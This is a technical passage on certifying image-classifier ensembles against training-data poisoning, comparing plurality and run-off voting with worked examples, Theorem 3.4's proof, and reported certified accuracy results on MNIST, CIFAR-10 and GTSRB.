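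The lead cannot change by more than $T$ votes, so the second round has little effect on an input where almost all voters choose one of the two leading classes. With only two classes, as in spam filtering, $T$ is zero and the second round repeats the first. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) reuse the run-off for a different defence in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, and they report only plurality results on their two-class problems because the run-off would not change them.

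### When the second round changes the answer

The voters for eliminated classes may also prefer the runner-up. Suppose eleven voters look at a photograph of a cat, and five choose cat, four dog and two deer. If both deer voters score dog above cat, dog wins the second round by 6 to 5, and the run-off misclassifies an image that the plurality vote got right. If the first-round votes had been six for cat, three for dog and two for deer, cat would still have won the second round, but its lead would have shrunk from 3 votes to 1. A single poison could then change the result of the run-off, but not that of the plurality vote.

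If the photograph had shown a dog, the run-off would have corrected a mistake with the same votes. The run-off misclassifies some images where the true class led round one and corrects some where it came second. When the true class comes third or lower, neither rule can get the image right. The change in clean accuracy is the number of images the run-off corrects minus the number it newly misclassifies, divided by the size of the test set.

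Rezaei and colleagues find that clean accuracy drops slightly. They explain that every voter takes part in the run-off, including those that are inaccurate on the input. This can lower accuracy even if each of these voters is better than a coin toss at choosing between the finalists. For example, if one voter is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker voters can outvote the stronger one.

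The same weak votes still help against an attacker, because each additional vote for a correct prediction is one more the attacker has to overcome. That is why Rezaei and colleagues see small losses at attack budgets near zero and gains at larger budgets.

### Can the scores of a mistaken voter be trusted?

Rezaei and colleagues argue that voters that chose neither leading class in the first round are still useful in the second, because choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among all of them. A voter can easily mistake a cat for a deer among ten classes and still rank cat above dog. They add that even information that is less reliable makes the attacker's problem harder.

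This answer is reasonable, but the two finalists are the classes that the ensemble confuses most on this image. Telling them apart is probably harder than telling apart a random pair such as cat and truck, so the remaining voters' preferences could be close to chance on many images.

The certificates provide some evidence that voters for eliminated classes don't choose between the finalists at random. The radius of a run-off can't exceed half the winner's lead in the final, because the attacker can always flip votes between the two finalists. If the run-off certifies the correct class to a larger radius than the plurality vote does, the voters for eliminated classes must have leaned towards the correct class on that image. Rezaei and colleagues measure such gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the gains could not have been consistent if these voters had chosen at random.

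Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the run-off on an ensemble in which each voter trains on all the images but sees only some of the pixels. An attacker who controls one pixel position, in both training and test images, can therefore influence only one voter. With the best number of voters for each voting rule, the median certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 13 pixels for the run-off and 11 for the plurality vote. On MNIST it was 12 for the run-off and 9 for the plurality vote. These radii count pixels rather than poisons, so they aren't comparable with those of DPA. But they show that voters that get the top class wrong can still rank the finalists usefully when the defender splits the data by pixel.

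### Other ways to count the votes

Once the defender has stored all the scores, each voter provides a full ranking of the classes, and these rankings can be counted in many ways. Rezaei and colleagues leave elections with more than two rounds to future work, noting that the certificate becomes harder to compute and the predictions depend more on unreliable scores.

Research on human elections supports the first concern. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) studies the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who can change the winner by voting differently. In DPA a poison controls one voter, so the largest radius provable under this assumption is the margin of victory minus one. Xia gives polynomial-time algorithms for computing the margin under plurality and under plurality with a run-off. For instant run-off voting, which eliminates the weakest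 candidate in each round until one remains, even deciding whether a single changed vote can change the winner is NP-complete.

Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues prove in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) that, with $n$ voters, approximating this margin to within a factor of $n^{1-\zeta}$ is NP-hard for any constant $\zeta > 0$. This hardness result is nearly as strong as possible, because the margin always lies between 1 and $n$.

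These results do not rule out a many-round certificate in practice, because the proofs let the number of candidates grow, while an image classifier may have only ten classes. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, by Blom, Teague and colleagues, computes exact margins for instant run-off elections with a branch-and-bound search. A certificate needs only a lower bound on the margin, and *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) covers such bounds for elections with several winners. But a defender would have to solve a separate election for every test input, and it is unclear how much a third round would add once all voters take part in the second.

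A designer could also skip the rounds and elect the class that beats every other class head-to-head. In the twenty-voter example this is cat, whose closest contest is 13 to 7 against deer. Each poison can move one vote from cat to deer, so three poisons make the tally 10 to 10, which cat wins on the tie rule. The radius is therefore 3, compared with 2 for the plurality vote, and it takes one line to calculate.

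This rule can also find a winner that the run-off misses. Suppose that of eleven voters, four rank cat first, four rank dog first and three rank deer first, and all the cat and dog voters rank deer second. Deer beats each rival 7 to 4 head to head, but the run-off eliminates it in the first round.

A pairwise winner does not always exist. If one voter ranks cat over dog over deer, a second dog over deer over cat, and a third deer over cat over dog, then each class loses one contest by 2 to 1. The designer therefore needs a fallback, such as the maximin rule, which picks the class whose worst head-to-head result is best.

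Xia shows that computing the exact maximin margin is NP-complete, but Hillebrand and colleagues use a simple approximation. One changed voter shifts the difference between the two best maximin scores by at most 4, so a quarter of this difference is a lower bound on the margin. The true margin is at most about twice this bound. In principle, the bound would already work as a poisoning certificate for DPA.

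The Borda count uses the rankings most fully. With ten classes, each voter gives 9 points to its first choice, 8 to its second and so on down to 0. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) used it to defend an image classifier against attackers who alter the test image. The method treats the upper layers of a single network as separate voters, and it was tested on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The evidence is experimental, with no guarantee. The design couldn't support a vote-counting certificate against poisoning either, because all the voters are parts of one network and a poisoned training set affects every one of them.

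Borda also has some theoretical support. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that among fair rules the Borda count best preserves an election's outcome when random errors corrupt some of the votes. The conjecture covers only rules that never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Without this condition, the conjectured optimum is the plurality vote, which can elect such a candidate. In the eleven-voter example with five votes for cat, cat already loses to dog. If the dog voters also score deer above cat, cat loses both contests but still wins the plurality vote.

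Heilman's simulations are less favourable to run-offs. In elections with three candidates, where instant run-off is the same as the two-round rule, each vote had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random ranking. This changed the winner in 7.8% of elections under instant run-off, compared with 6.6% under both plurality and Borda. Heilman suggests that complicated rules give corrupted votes more opportunities to change the result.

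However, the simulated voters rank the candidates at random, so the eliminated candidate's supporters split evenly between the finalists on average. In the formula above, $q$ is then about one half, and a run-off gives no advantage. Trained classifiers do not rank classes at random, and a poisoner chooses which voters to corrupt.

The Borda count is highly vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose all 250 voters rank cat first and dog second out of ten classes. Each voter adds only 1 point to cat's lead over dog, but a poisoned voter that ranks dog first and cat last subtracts 9. Each poisoned voter therefore cuts the 250-point lead by 10, so 26 are enough for dog to overtake cat. A plurality vote or a run-off would withstand 125 poisoned voters on the same rankings.

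As of October 2026, no published certificate against data poisoning appears to use the Borda count or pairwise winners. The exact certificate that Mohgaonkar and colleagues published in 2026 for partition ensembles under label poisoning still uses a plurality vote.

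## Computing the certified radius of a run-off

In the twenty-voter example, cat beats dog by 14 votes to 6 in the final. If the attacker could target only that final, the certified radius would be 4, because four poisons would produce a 10-10 tie, which cat wins. The actual radius is 3 because the attacker can also change which classes reach the final. Rezaei and colleagues count the poisons needed for each way of overturning the result, and the smallest count determines the radius.

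### Three ways to overturn the result

In the first round, cat has nine votes, dog five, deer four and bird two, and cat wins ties.

The most direct attack is to make dog win the final. Each poisoned voter that switches from cat to dog cuts cat's lead by 2, so the attacker needs five poisons to turn cat's 14 to 6 lead into a 9 to 11 loss.

The attacker can also replace dog in the final with a class that does better against cat. Deer is one vote behind dog in the first round and would lose to cat by 13 to 7 in the final. Of the 13 voters that score cat above deer, nine chose cat, so the other four chose dog or bird. Only two voters chose bird, so at least two of these four chose dog. If the attacker poisons one of these dog voters so that it chooses deer, deer overtakes dog by five votes to four, and cat's lead over deer falls to 12 to 8. Poisoning three cat voters to choose deer as well puts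 deer ahead of cat by 11 to 9. Deer then reaches the final and wins it, after four poisons in total.

The attacker's last option is to keep cat out of the final, where its 14 votes against dog would count. With four poisons, the attacker can move two cat voters to dog and two to deer, which gives dog seven votes, deer six and cat five. Three poisons are not enough, because cat would keep six votes and dog and deer would have twelve between them. The attacker could at best force a three-way tie, and cat would then reach the final on the tie rule.

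An attack can change the prediction only by keeping cat out of the final or by making cat lose the final to dog or some other class.

### Two building blocks

The certificate requires two kinds of count, the number of poisons needed for one class to beat another and the number needed for two classes to beat a third at the same time.

A class $a$ beats a class $x$ if it has more votes, or the same number of votes and a smaller index. Define the gap as

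$$g(x, a) = n_x - n_a + \mathbb{1}[a > x].$$

This gap is positive as long as $x$ is ahead, and $a$ beats $x$ once the gap is zero or less. It is one larger than the vote gap in the plurality condition for DPA.

With fewer poisons than the one-rival certificate $\mathrm{Cert}_1(x; a)$, the attacker cannot make $a$ beat $x$. With fewer than the two-rival certificate $\mathrm{Cert}_2(x; a, b)$, the attacker cannot make both $a$ and $b$ beat $x$. Neither certificate has to equal the exact minimum number of poisons the attacker needs. If one is lower than that minimum, the certified radius is still valid but may be smaller than it could be.

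The one-rival certificate works on any set of votes between two classes, so the defender can use it on the voters' first choices in the first round and on the head-to-head votes in the final. Let $\mathrm{Cert}_1^{\mathrm{final}}(x; a)$ be the certificate for the head-to-head votes.

### Theorem 3.4

Let $c$ be the class that the run-off predicts and $s$ the other finalist. The number of poisons needed to keep $c$ out of the final is at least

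$$R_1 = \min_{\substack{a, b \neq c \\ a \neq b}} \mathrm{Cert}_2(c;\, a, b),$$

and the number needed to beat $c$ in the final is at least

$$R_2 = \min_{a \neq c}\; \max\left\{ \mathrm{Cert}_1(s;\, a),\; \mathrm{Cert}_1^{\mathrm{final}}(c;\, a) \right\}.$$

When $a$ is $s$ itself, the first term in the maximum is 0, because $s$ is already in the final. Theorem 3.4 of Rezaei and colleagues states that the run-off predicts $c$ for every training set $D'$ with

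$$|D \ominus D'| < \min(R_1, R_2).$$

To prove it, suppose that the run-off predicts a class other than $c$ after training on $D'$. If $c$ did not reach the final, at least two classes $a$ and $b$ beat it in the first round. By the definition of the two-rival certificate, the attacker used at least $\mathrm{Cert}_2(c; a, b)$ poisons, which is at least $R_1$.

If $c$ reached the final, it lost to some class $a$. The final has only two places, so if $a$ is not $s$, then $s$ did not reach it and $a$ beat $s$ in the first round, which took at least $\mathrm{Cert}_1(s; a)$ poisons. Class $a$ also beat $c$ head to head, which took at least $\mathrm{Cert}_1^{\mathrm{final}}(c; a)$ poisons. The attacker therefore used at least as many poisons as the larger of these two numbers, which is at least $R_2$. In both cases $|D \ominus D'|$ is at least $\min(R_1, R_2)$, which proves the theorem.

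The theorem takes the maximum instead of the sum because one poison can help a class both reach the run-off and win it. In the attack with deer, the poisoned dog voter helped deer overtake dog and also took a head-to-head vote from cat. The attacker needs one poison for deer to overtake dog and four for it to beat cat, and the same four achieve both. Adding the two counts would give 5 and overstate how many poisons the prediction can withstand.

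The proof does not depend on how the defender divided the training data, so the theorem holds for any ensemble with valid one-rival and two-rival certificates. Hammoudeh and Lowd apply it to their ensemble that splits images by pixel.

### Counting poisons with disjoint subsets

In DPA, one poison cuts the gap by at most 2, so the one-rival certificate is half the gap, rounded up:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_1(x; a) = \max\left(0, \left\lceil \frac{g(x,a)}{2} \right\rceil\right).$$

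The same formula applies to the final, with head-to-head votes in place of first choices.

The two-rival certificate has to track two gaps. Let $i$ be the gap between $c$ and one rival and $j$ the gap between $c$ and another. The attacker gains most by poisoning a voter that backs $c$. If that voter switches to the first rival, $i$ falls by 2, because $c$ loses a vote and the rival gains one. Meanwhile $j$ falls by 1, because $c$ has lost a vote. If the voter switches to the other rival, $i$ falls by 1 and $j$ by 2. Poisoning any other voter lowers the two gaps by no more than one of these choices does. The fewest poisons that close both gaps therefore satisfy

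$$dp[i,j] = 1 + \min\left(dp[i-1,\, j-2],\; dp[i-2,\, j-1]\right),$$

with $dp[i,j] = 0$ when neither gap is positive. This is a dynamic programme, which means that the defender fills in a table from small gaps to large ones and looks up earlier entries instead of recalculating them.

A gap is zero or negative from the start when the predicted class came second in the first round. In the earlier eleven-voter example, where cat has five votes, dog four and deer two, dog wins the final by 6 to 5. Cat is already ahead of dog in the first round, so the attacker only has to lift deer above dog to keep dog out of the final. The gaps are $-1$ for cat and 3 for deer, for which the table gives two poisons. But one poison is enough to beat dog in the final, so the certified radius is 0.

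The recurrence also has a closed form. Suppose the attacker spends $t$ poisons. Together they can lower the sum of the two gaps by $3t$ and each single gap by at most $2t$. All three limits have to be large enough, and if they are, the attacker can divide the poisons between the two rivals so that both gaps close. For gaps that are not both negative,

$$dp[i,j] = \max\left( \left\lceil \frac{i}{2} \right\rceil,\; \left\lceil \frac{j}{2} \right\rceil,\; \left\lceil \frac{i+j}{3} \right\rceil \right).$$

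An implementation can use this formula instead of a table, or compute both and check that they agree. Neither value decreases when a gap grows, so with disjoint subsets the two rivals closest to $c$ in the first round are always the pair that takes the least poisoning to lift above $c$.

### The twenty voters, worked in full

The first-round gaps between cat and its two closest rivals are $9 - 5 + 1 = 5$ for dog and $9 - 4 + 1 = 6$ for deer. The extra 1 is there because cat wins ties. The recurrence gives

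$$dp[5,6] = 1 + \min(dp[4,4],\, dp[3,5]) = 1 + \min(3, 3) = 4,$$

and the closed form gives the same result, since $\lceil 11/3 \rceil = 4$. The attacker can alternate between the two rivals. Moving a cat voter to deer changes the gaps from (5, 6) to (4, 4). Moving one to dog gives (2, 3), another to deer gives (1, 1), and a fourth to dog gives (−1, 0), which leaves both rivals ahead of cat.

For the final, the defender checks every class that might face cat.

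| Opponent in the final | First-round gap to dog | Poisons to overtake dog | Head-to-head vote with cat | Gap to cat | Poisons to beat cat | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | already in the final | 0 | 14 to 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Deer | 2 | 1 | 13 to 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Bird | 4 | 2 | 15 to 5 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

So $R_1 = R_2 = 4$, and their minimum, 4, is the smallest budget that might change the prediction. The certified radius is one less, 3. Plain plurality voting has a certified radius of 2 on the same votes.

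Hammoudeh and Lowd restate the certificate so that it returns the radius directly. They use gaps that are one smaller and round the halves down instead of up. For the three opponents this gives 4, 3 and 5, and their version of the table gives 3 for the pair of dog and deer, so the radius is again 3. Their table has different base cases. An entry is zero when neither gap exceeds 1, unless both equal 1, in which case a single poison cannot close both.

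If cat wins the plurality vote, keeping it out of the final takes at least as many poisons as overturning that vote, because the attacker must raise two classes above cat instead of one. So if a run-off certifies a smaller radius than the plurality vote for the same prediction, the cause must be a weak result for cat in one of the head-to-head votes.

### Where the count is too cautious

Hammoudeh and Lowd changed the base cases to make their guarantee tight against a worst-case attacker, who can change a poisoned voter's scores in any way. The count for keeping a class out of the final is exact under this assumption. The count for the final can still be too low, because it assumes the same poisoned voters can always both overtake the other finalist and beat the predicted class.

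Suppose that twelve of 23 voters choose cat, seven choose dog and four choose deer. The dog voters all score deer above cat, and the deer voters all score cat above dog. Cat beats dog in the final by 16 to 7, but would beat deer by only 12 to 11. It takes two poisons for deer to overtake dog, whose adjusted gap is 4, and one for deer to beat cat. Deer must do both to win, so the larger count, 2, applies and the certified radius is 1.

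In fact, no attack with two poisons can change this prediction. Deer can overtake dog only if both poisons move dog voters to deer, but those voters already score deer above cat, so cat would still win the final 12 to 11. If the attacker instead uses one poison on a cat voter to win the head-to-head vote, dog and deer tie at six votes each and dog reaches the final under the tie rule. The attacker needs a third poison, so the true radius is 2, the same as the plurality vote's. The run-off certificate gives only 1 because its bound is loose.

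The certificate can also be too low when several classes are close behind the finalists. It counts only the poisons needed for the new class to overtake $s$, but a class must overtake all but one of its rivals to reach the final. Suppose dog and deer both have five votes and bird has one. Three poisons can move three votes from dog to bird, which puts bird ahead of dog by four to two, but deer still has five votes and takes second place. The attacker needs four poisons to get bird into the final alongside cat by taking votes from dog and deer.

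With disjoint subsets, a defender could avoid these losses by using Xia's polynomial-time algorithm to compute the exact minimum, which is the election's margin of victory. The theorem's formula is easier to implement and also works when one poison affects several voters.

An exact count would still rely on the assumption that one poison is enough to change a voter. For attacks that only flip labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use knowledge of how each voter responds to flipped labels. Their certificate covers plurality votes, and extending it to a run-off would require the same knowledge about every head-to-head vote.

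### One rival with overlapping subsets

When the voters train on overlapping subsets, the one-rival certificate is the smallest number of buckets whose combined poisoning power in favour of the rival reaches the gap. The poisoning powers come from Finite Aggregation.

In the first round, the defender needs these counts for two leaders. The predicted class must stay ahead of all but one of its rivals, and the other finalist $s$ must stay ahead of any class that could replace it. A bucket's power differs between the two calculations. If all its voters choose dog, it has no power to help dog overtake cat, but it has the maximum power, $2d$, to help deer overtake dog.

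In the second round, every voter votes for one of two classes. Poisoning a voter that voted for $c$ can reduce the gap by 2, and poisoning one that already voted for the opponent can't reduce it. The power of bucket $j$ is therefore twice the number of its $d$ voters that score $c$ above the opponent. Overlap raises the radius only if the voters of each bucket disagree in the head-to-head vote. The winner usually gets a larger share of the votes in the second round than in the first, so there is less disagreement and overlap helps less.

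### Two rivals with overlapping subsets

The table for two rivals doesn't work with overlapping partitions, because it requires every poison to have one of the same two effects. A poisoned bucket controls $d$ voters with different first choices, and the attacker can switch each voter to either rival. The effect of a poison depends on the bucket, and poisoning the same bucket twice gains nothing, so the two gaps alone don't determine what the attacker can still do.

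One could fill a larger table one bucket at a time, recording the best value of one gap for each value of the other and each number of poisons. With $k = 50$, $d = 32$ and up to 25 poisons, this takes about 2 billion steps for each pair of rivals, or about 76 billion per image with ten classes. This method would still count a voter twice if two poisoned buckets share it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the optimal radius for overlapping feature subsets is NP-hard in general.

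Rezaei and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the two gaps. Two rivals $a$ and $b$ can both beat $c$ only if $g(c,a)$ and $g(c,b)$ are both zero or less, so their sum must be zero or less as well. The defender can work out how much each poisoned voter can reduce the sum:

| Voter's original choice | Attacker's best move | Change in the sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The winner $c$ | Switch to $a$ or $b$ | −3 |
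| A fourth class | Switch to $a$ or $b$ | −1 |
| One of the rivals, $a$ or $b$ | Any | 0 |

A voter that leaves $c$ for $a$ lowers the gap to $a$ by 2 and the gap to $b$ by 1, which makes 3. A voter that leaves a fourth class for $a$ lowers only the gap to $a$. Moving a voter from $a$ to $b$ closes one gap by 1 and widens the other by 1, so the sum stays the same. In the notation of the one-rival power, where $n_{c|j}$ is the number of votes for $c$ among the voters of bucket $j$, the two-rival power is

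$$\mathrm{pw}_j(a, b) = d + 2n_{c|j} - n_{a|j} - n_{b|j}.$$

The defender again sorts the buckets and counts how many it takes for the total power to reach $g(c,a) + g(c,b)$.

For the bucket whose five voters choose cat, cat, dog, bird and cat, the power in favour of dog and deer together is $3 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 10$. The attacker can choose how to divide this total between the two gaps. Making all five voters choose dog cuts the gap to dog by 7 and the gap to deer by 3, while making all five choose deer cuts them by 2 and 8. Each voter switched to deer instead of dog moves one unit of the reduction from the dog gap to the deer gap.

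Adding the gaps is an example of weak duality from optimisation. The defender replaces two conditions with a weighted sum of them. Every attack that meets both conditions also meets the summed condition, so the smallest attack that meets the sum is no larger than the smallest that meets both. But the sum can be zero while one gap is still positive, so the one-rival certificates for $a$ and $b$ are useful lower bounds too. The largest of the three numbers is a valid two-rival certificate. With disjoint subsets, these numbers are the three terms of the closed form for $dp[i,j]$.

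The largest of the three bounds is safe, but it can be too low, because the defender checks each condition against the buckets that help the attacker most with it, and these can differ between conditions. For a fixed set of buckets that share no voters, the attacker succeeds exactly when that one set meets all three conditions.

Suppose the gap to dog is 6 and the gap to deer is 0, so deer is already ahead of cat. Each bucket has three voters, either three for deer or one for cat and two for dog. Poisoning two deer buckets can close the gap to dog, because each voter that switches from deer to dog reduces it by 1. But these switches take six votes from deer, which puts it behind cat. Poisoning two mixed buckets can lower the sum of the gaps by the required 6, but reduces the gap to dog by only 4. Each bound gives 2, although the attacker needs three poisons.

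Different weights can recover the loss in this case. If the defender counts the gap to dog twice and the gap to deer once, the total gap is 12. A deer bucket reduces it by 3 and a mixed bucket by 5, so two buckets are not enough to close it and the certificate rises to 3. Any non-negative weights give a valid bound, so the defender can keep the best one.

As in the plurality bound for overlapping subsets, the sum of powers can count a shared voter more than once, which can only overstate the attacker's strength.

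### A run-off with 39 voters

The run-off can be applied to the ring of 39 voters from Finite Aggregation, with $k = 13$ and $d = 3$, where each bucket reaches three neighbouring voters. Cat has 18 votes, dog 10, deer 9 and bird 2, and the plurality vote has a certified radius of 1. Suppose that every voter that does not choose cat ranks it second, which is the most favourable case for a run-off.

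| Attack | Gap to close | Strongest bucket | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and deer both beat cat in the first round | 9 + 10 = 19 | 6 | 4 |
| Dog beats cat in the final (29 to 10) | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Deer overtakes dog in the first round | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Deer beats cat in the final (30 to 9) | 22 | 6 | 4 |
| Bird overtakes dog in the first round | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Bird beats cat in the final (37 to 2) | 36 | 6 | 6 |

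Each row has enough buckets with the maximum power that the number of poisons needed is the gap divided by that power, rounded up. Deer needs 4 poisons (the larger of 1 and 4), and bird needs 6 (the larger of 3 and 6). The other two pairs that could eliminate cat in the first round also need at least 4. The smallest harmful budget is therefore 4 poisons, so the certified radius is 3.

Overlap raises the number of poisons needed to close the first-round gap of 19 from three to four. No bucket reaches more than two cat voters, so the strongest bucket has a power of 6 instead of the possible 9. Three poisons would be enough at a power of 9, but not at 6. Overlap doesn't help in the final against dog, because nine buckets reach only deer and bird voters, who all support cat in that round, so those buckets have full power.

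### What the calculation costs

With disjoint subsets, the calculation takes negligible time. For 250 voters and ten classes, the defender counts the first choices, compares scores for nine head-to-head votes (2,250 comparisons), and evaluates a few formulas. Hammoudeh and Lowd fill their table once and reuse it for every input. The number of entries is about the square of the number of voters. After that, the first-round check takes time proportional to the square of the number of classes. Certifying one CIFAR-10 prediction with 115 voters took 7.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

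With overlapping subsets, the defender computes the powers of all $kd$ buckets for every rival and every pair of rivals. Adding up the powers separately each time would take $kd^2$ operations per pair. It is cheaper to first count, for each bucket, how many of its voters choose each class and how many prefer $c$ in each head-to-head vote. This takes about $Ckd^2$ operations for $C$ classes. Each bucket's power then follows from a few of these counts, and the remaining work is to sort one list of $kd$ powers for each rival or pair. The total is

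$$O\left(Ckd^2 + C^2kd\log(kd)\right)$$

per input.

For CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, computing the counts takes about 512,000 additions. The defender then sorts 62 lists of 1,600 numbers: 36 for pairs of rivals, 9 for single rivals of the predicted class in the first round, 8 for classes that could replace the other finalist and 9 for the final. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching 861 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. At $d = 16$, the defender sorts 986 lists of 800 numbers per GTSRB image. The lists are short, and the defender can process test images in parallel.

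## How much certified radius each refinement gains

At equal $k$, overlap and the run-off each raise the certified fraction by at most about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues (2022) measured FA and Rezaei and colleagues (2023) measured the run-off, both on the test bed that Levine and Feizi built for DPA, so the figures can be compared.

### The shared test bed

The experiments use five settings: MNIST with $k = 1{,}200$, CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $k = 250$, and GTSRB with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Every voter is a Network-in-Network, a compact image classifier from 2014 that slides small neural networks across the image instead of the linear filters of an ordinary convolutional network. Wang and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's training settings, which randomly mirror the training images for CIFAR-10 but not for digits or traffic signs, since a mirrored "turn left" sign means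 "turn right".

Wang and colleagues compare FA with DPA at the same $k$, which gives FA $d$ times as many classifiers. On MNIST with $d = 32$, FA has 38,400 classifiers and DPA has 1,200. FA looks less favourable when both methods use the same amount of training compute.

### Overlap against disjoint subsets

For each setting, the table lists the certified fraction at a small, a medium and a large budget, using the largest $d$ that Wang and colleagues trained.

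| Setting | Attack budget | DPA | FA | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $k = 1{,}200$, $d = 32$ | 50 | 94.12% | 94.63% | 0.51 |
| | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 3.05 |
| | 400 | 61.78% | 64.34% | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 3 | 63.15% | 65.40% | 2.25 |
| | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 3.87 |
| | 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 250$, $d = 16$ | 10 | 44.31% | 46.52% | 2.21 |
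| | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 3.55 |
| | 50 | 13.55% | 15.79% | 2.24 |
| GTSRB, $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 3 | 85.09% | 85.95% | 0.86 |
| | 15 | 64.14% | 66.32% | 2.18 |
| | 24 | 14.27% | 17.61% | 3.34 |
| GTSRB, $k = 100$, $d = 32$ | 5 | 46.16% | 48.39% | 2.23 |
| | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 4.77 |
| | 25 | 17.16% | 19.93% | 2.77 |

The largest gains are 3.05 points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, the gain is just enough to raise the median certified radius from 9 to 10.

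In most settings the gain peaks at a middle budget. A tighter bound adds an image to the certified set only if its DPA radius was just below the budget, so the gain depends on how much the radii increase and how many images have radii near that budget. The upper limit on the increase is highest at a vote margin of about 0.41. For $k = 50$, this margin gives a DPA radius of 10, which is where the CIFAR-10 gain peaks. For $k = 250$, it gives a radius of about 52, but few CIFAR-10 images have a margin that large when each voter is trained on only 200 images, and the gain peaks at a budget near 20.

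FA's gain over DPA is small unless $d$ is large. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and a budget of 10, it is 0.18 points at $d = 5$, 0.96 at $d = 8$, 2.41 at $d = 16$ and 3.87 at $d = 32$. At $d = 3$ and $k = 250$, FA falls behind DPA at three of the five listed budgets, by up to 0.30 points.

### Radius gained on the same voters

The certified fractions above come from two different sets of trained networks, so some of the difference is due to randomness in training. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the $kd$ voters of FA once and computed two certificates from the same votes. One uses Theorem 2 with the actual bucket powers, and the other counts the full $2d$ votes for every poison, as DPA does. For each test image, the difference between the two radii is due entirely to the tighter bound.

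| Setting | $d$ | Images with a larger radius | Average gain among them | Average gain per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $k = 1{,}200$ | 32 | 58.01% | 17.91 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 50$ | 32 | 37.92% | 1.18 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 250$ | 16 | 50.40% | 3.21 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB, $k = 50$ | 32 | 29.66% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| GTSRB, $k = 100$ | 32 | 46.71% | 2.41 | 1.1 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is the fairest single measure of the gain from overlap, because the 17.91 for MNIST excludes the 42% of digits that gained nothing. On CIFAR-10, with sensitivity equivalent to 50 subsets, the average image's certified radius grows by less than half a poison, on top of a median radius of 9.

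Certified radii are whole numbers, so an image's radius either grows by at least one poison or stays the same. An average gain of 1.18 among the images that gained means that at least 82% of them gained exactly one. At $d = 5$ and $d = 8$, every image that gained did so by exactly one. With $k = 50$, Theorem 2 presumably weakens the attacker slightly for many images without increasing their radius, because the improvement is too small to add a whole poison.

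Misclassified images can't gain, since their radius stays at −1. Among the images the ensemble classifies correctly, 54% gain on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and 90% with $k = 250$. On GTSRB, 33% gain with $k = 50$ and 84% with $k = 100$. The ensembles with more and weaker voters gain more often because their votes are more divided and their radii are larger relative to the rounding.

Doubling $d$ from 16 to 32 roughly doubles the gain per image on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ (0.23 to 0.45) and on GTSRB with $k = 50$ (0.19 to 0.36). On MNIST the gain rises from 4.5 to 10.4. The gain shows no sign of levelling off in these ranges, though the ceiling derived earlier guarantees that it eventually will.

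The two measurements can be checked against each other, because the average gain in radius per test image must equal the improvements in certified fraction summed over all budgets. For example, an image whose radius rises by three joins the certified set at three more budgets. For CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, interpolating between the published budgets gives a total of about 0.5 poisons per image, of which the tighter bound accounts for 0.45. The rest would come from slightly better voters (clean accuracy is 70.44% against 70.15%) and from the smaller tie correction, which the comparison on the same votes leaves out.

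### Traffic signs at a budget of 24

The largest gains usually come at middle budgets, but the GTSRB ensemble with $k = 50$ has its largest gain, 3.34 points, at a budget of 24, almost the highest that 50 voters can certify. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ties.

To certify 24 poisons, DPA needs a vote gap of 48 after the tie correction. A tally of 49 to 1 gives exactly 48, but if the dissenting voter chose a class with a smaller index than the winner's, the correction lowers the gap to 47 and the radius to 23. Whether DPA certifies the image at this budget then depends on which wrong sign one voter picked. The correction matters less at lower budgets because it lowers the radius only when the gap is even, which is always true with one dissenter but only about half the time when votes are scattered over several classes.

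In FA with $d = 8$, the correction is one vote in 400, which almost never matters. That ensemble gains 2.56 points at a budget of 24 but certifies 0.81 points less than DPA at a budget of 15. Overlap itself can't explain the gain, because when 98% of the voters agree, about 85% of all groups of eight are unanimous, so the attacker has far more full-power buckets than the 24 it needs.

The size of the gain is also plausible for a tie effect. DPA's certified fraction falls from 64.14% at a budget of 15 to 14.27% at a budget of 24, or about 5.5 points per poison. One vote of margin is equivalent to half a poison, which corresponds to nearly 3 points. Excluding the gain that may come from ties, the largest gain from overlap in this setting is 2.18 points, at a budget of 15.

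### What the run-off adds

Rezaei and colleagues applied the run-off separately to DPA's and FA's voters and compared each result with the plurality vote. The table shows the largest gain on each dataset, in points of certified fraction, next to the best gains from overlap alone.

| Dataset | Overlap, against DPA | Run-off on DPA voters, against DPA | Run-off on FA voters, against FA |
|---|---|---|---|
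| MNIST | 3.05 | 4.73 | 4.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.87 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| GTSRB | 4.77 | 4.02 | 3.54 |

Run-off voting does better than overlapping partitions on two of the three datasets. Each figure is the best of many settings and budgets, so typical gains are smaller. Rezaei and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3 to 4 points in their abstract.

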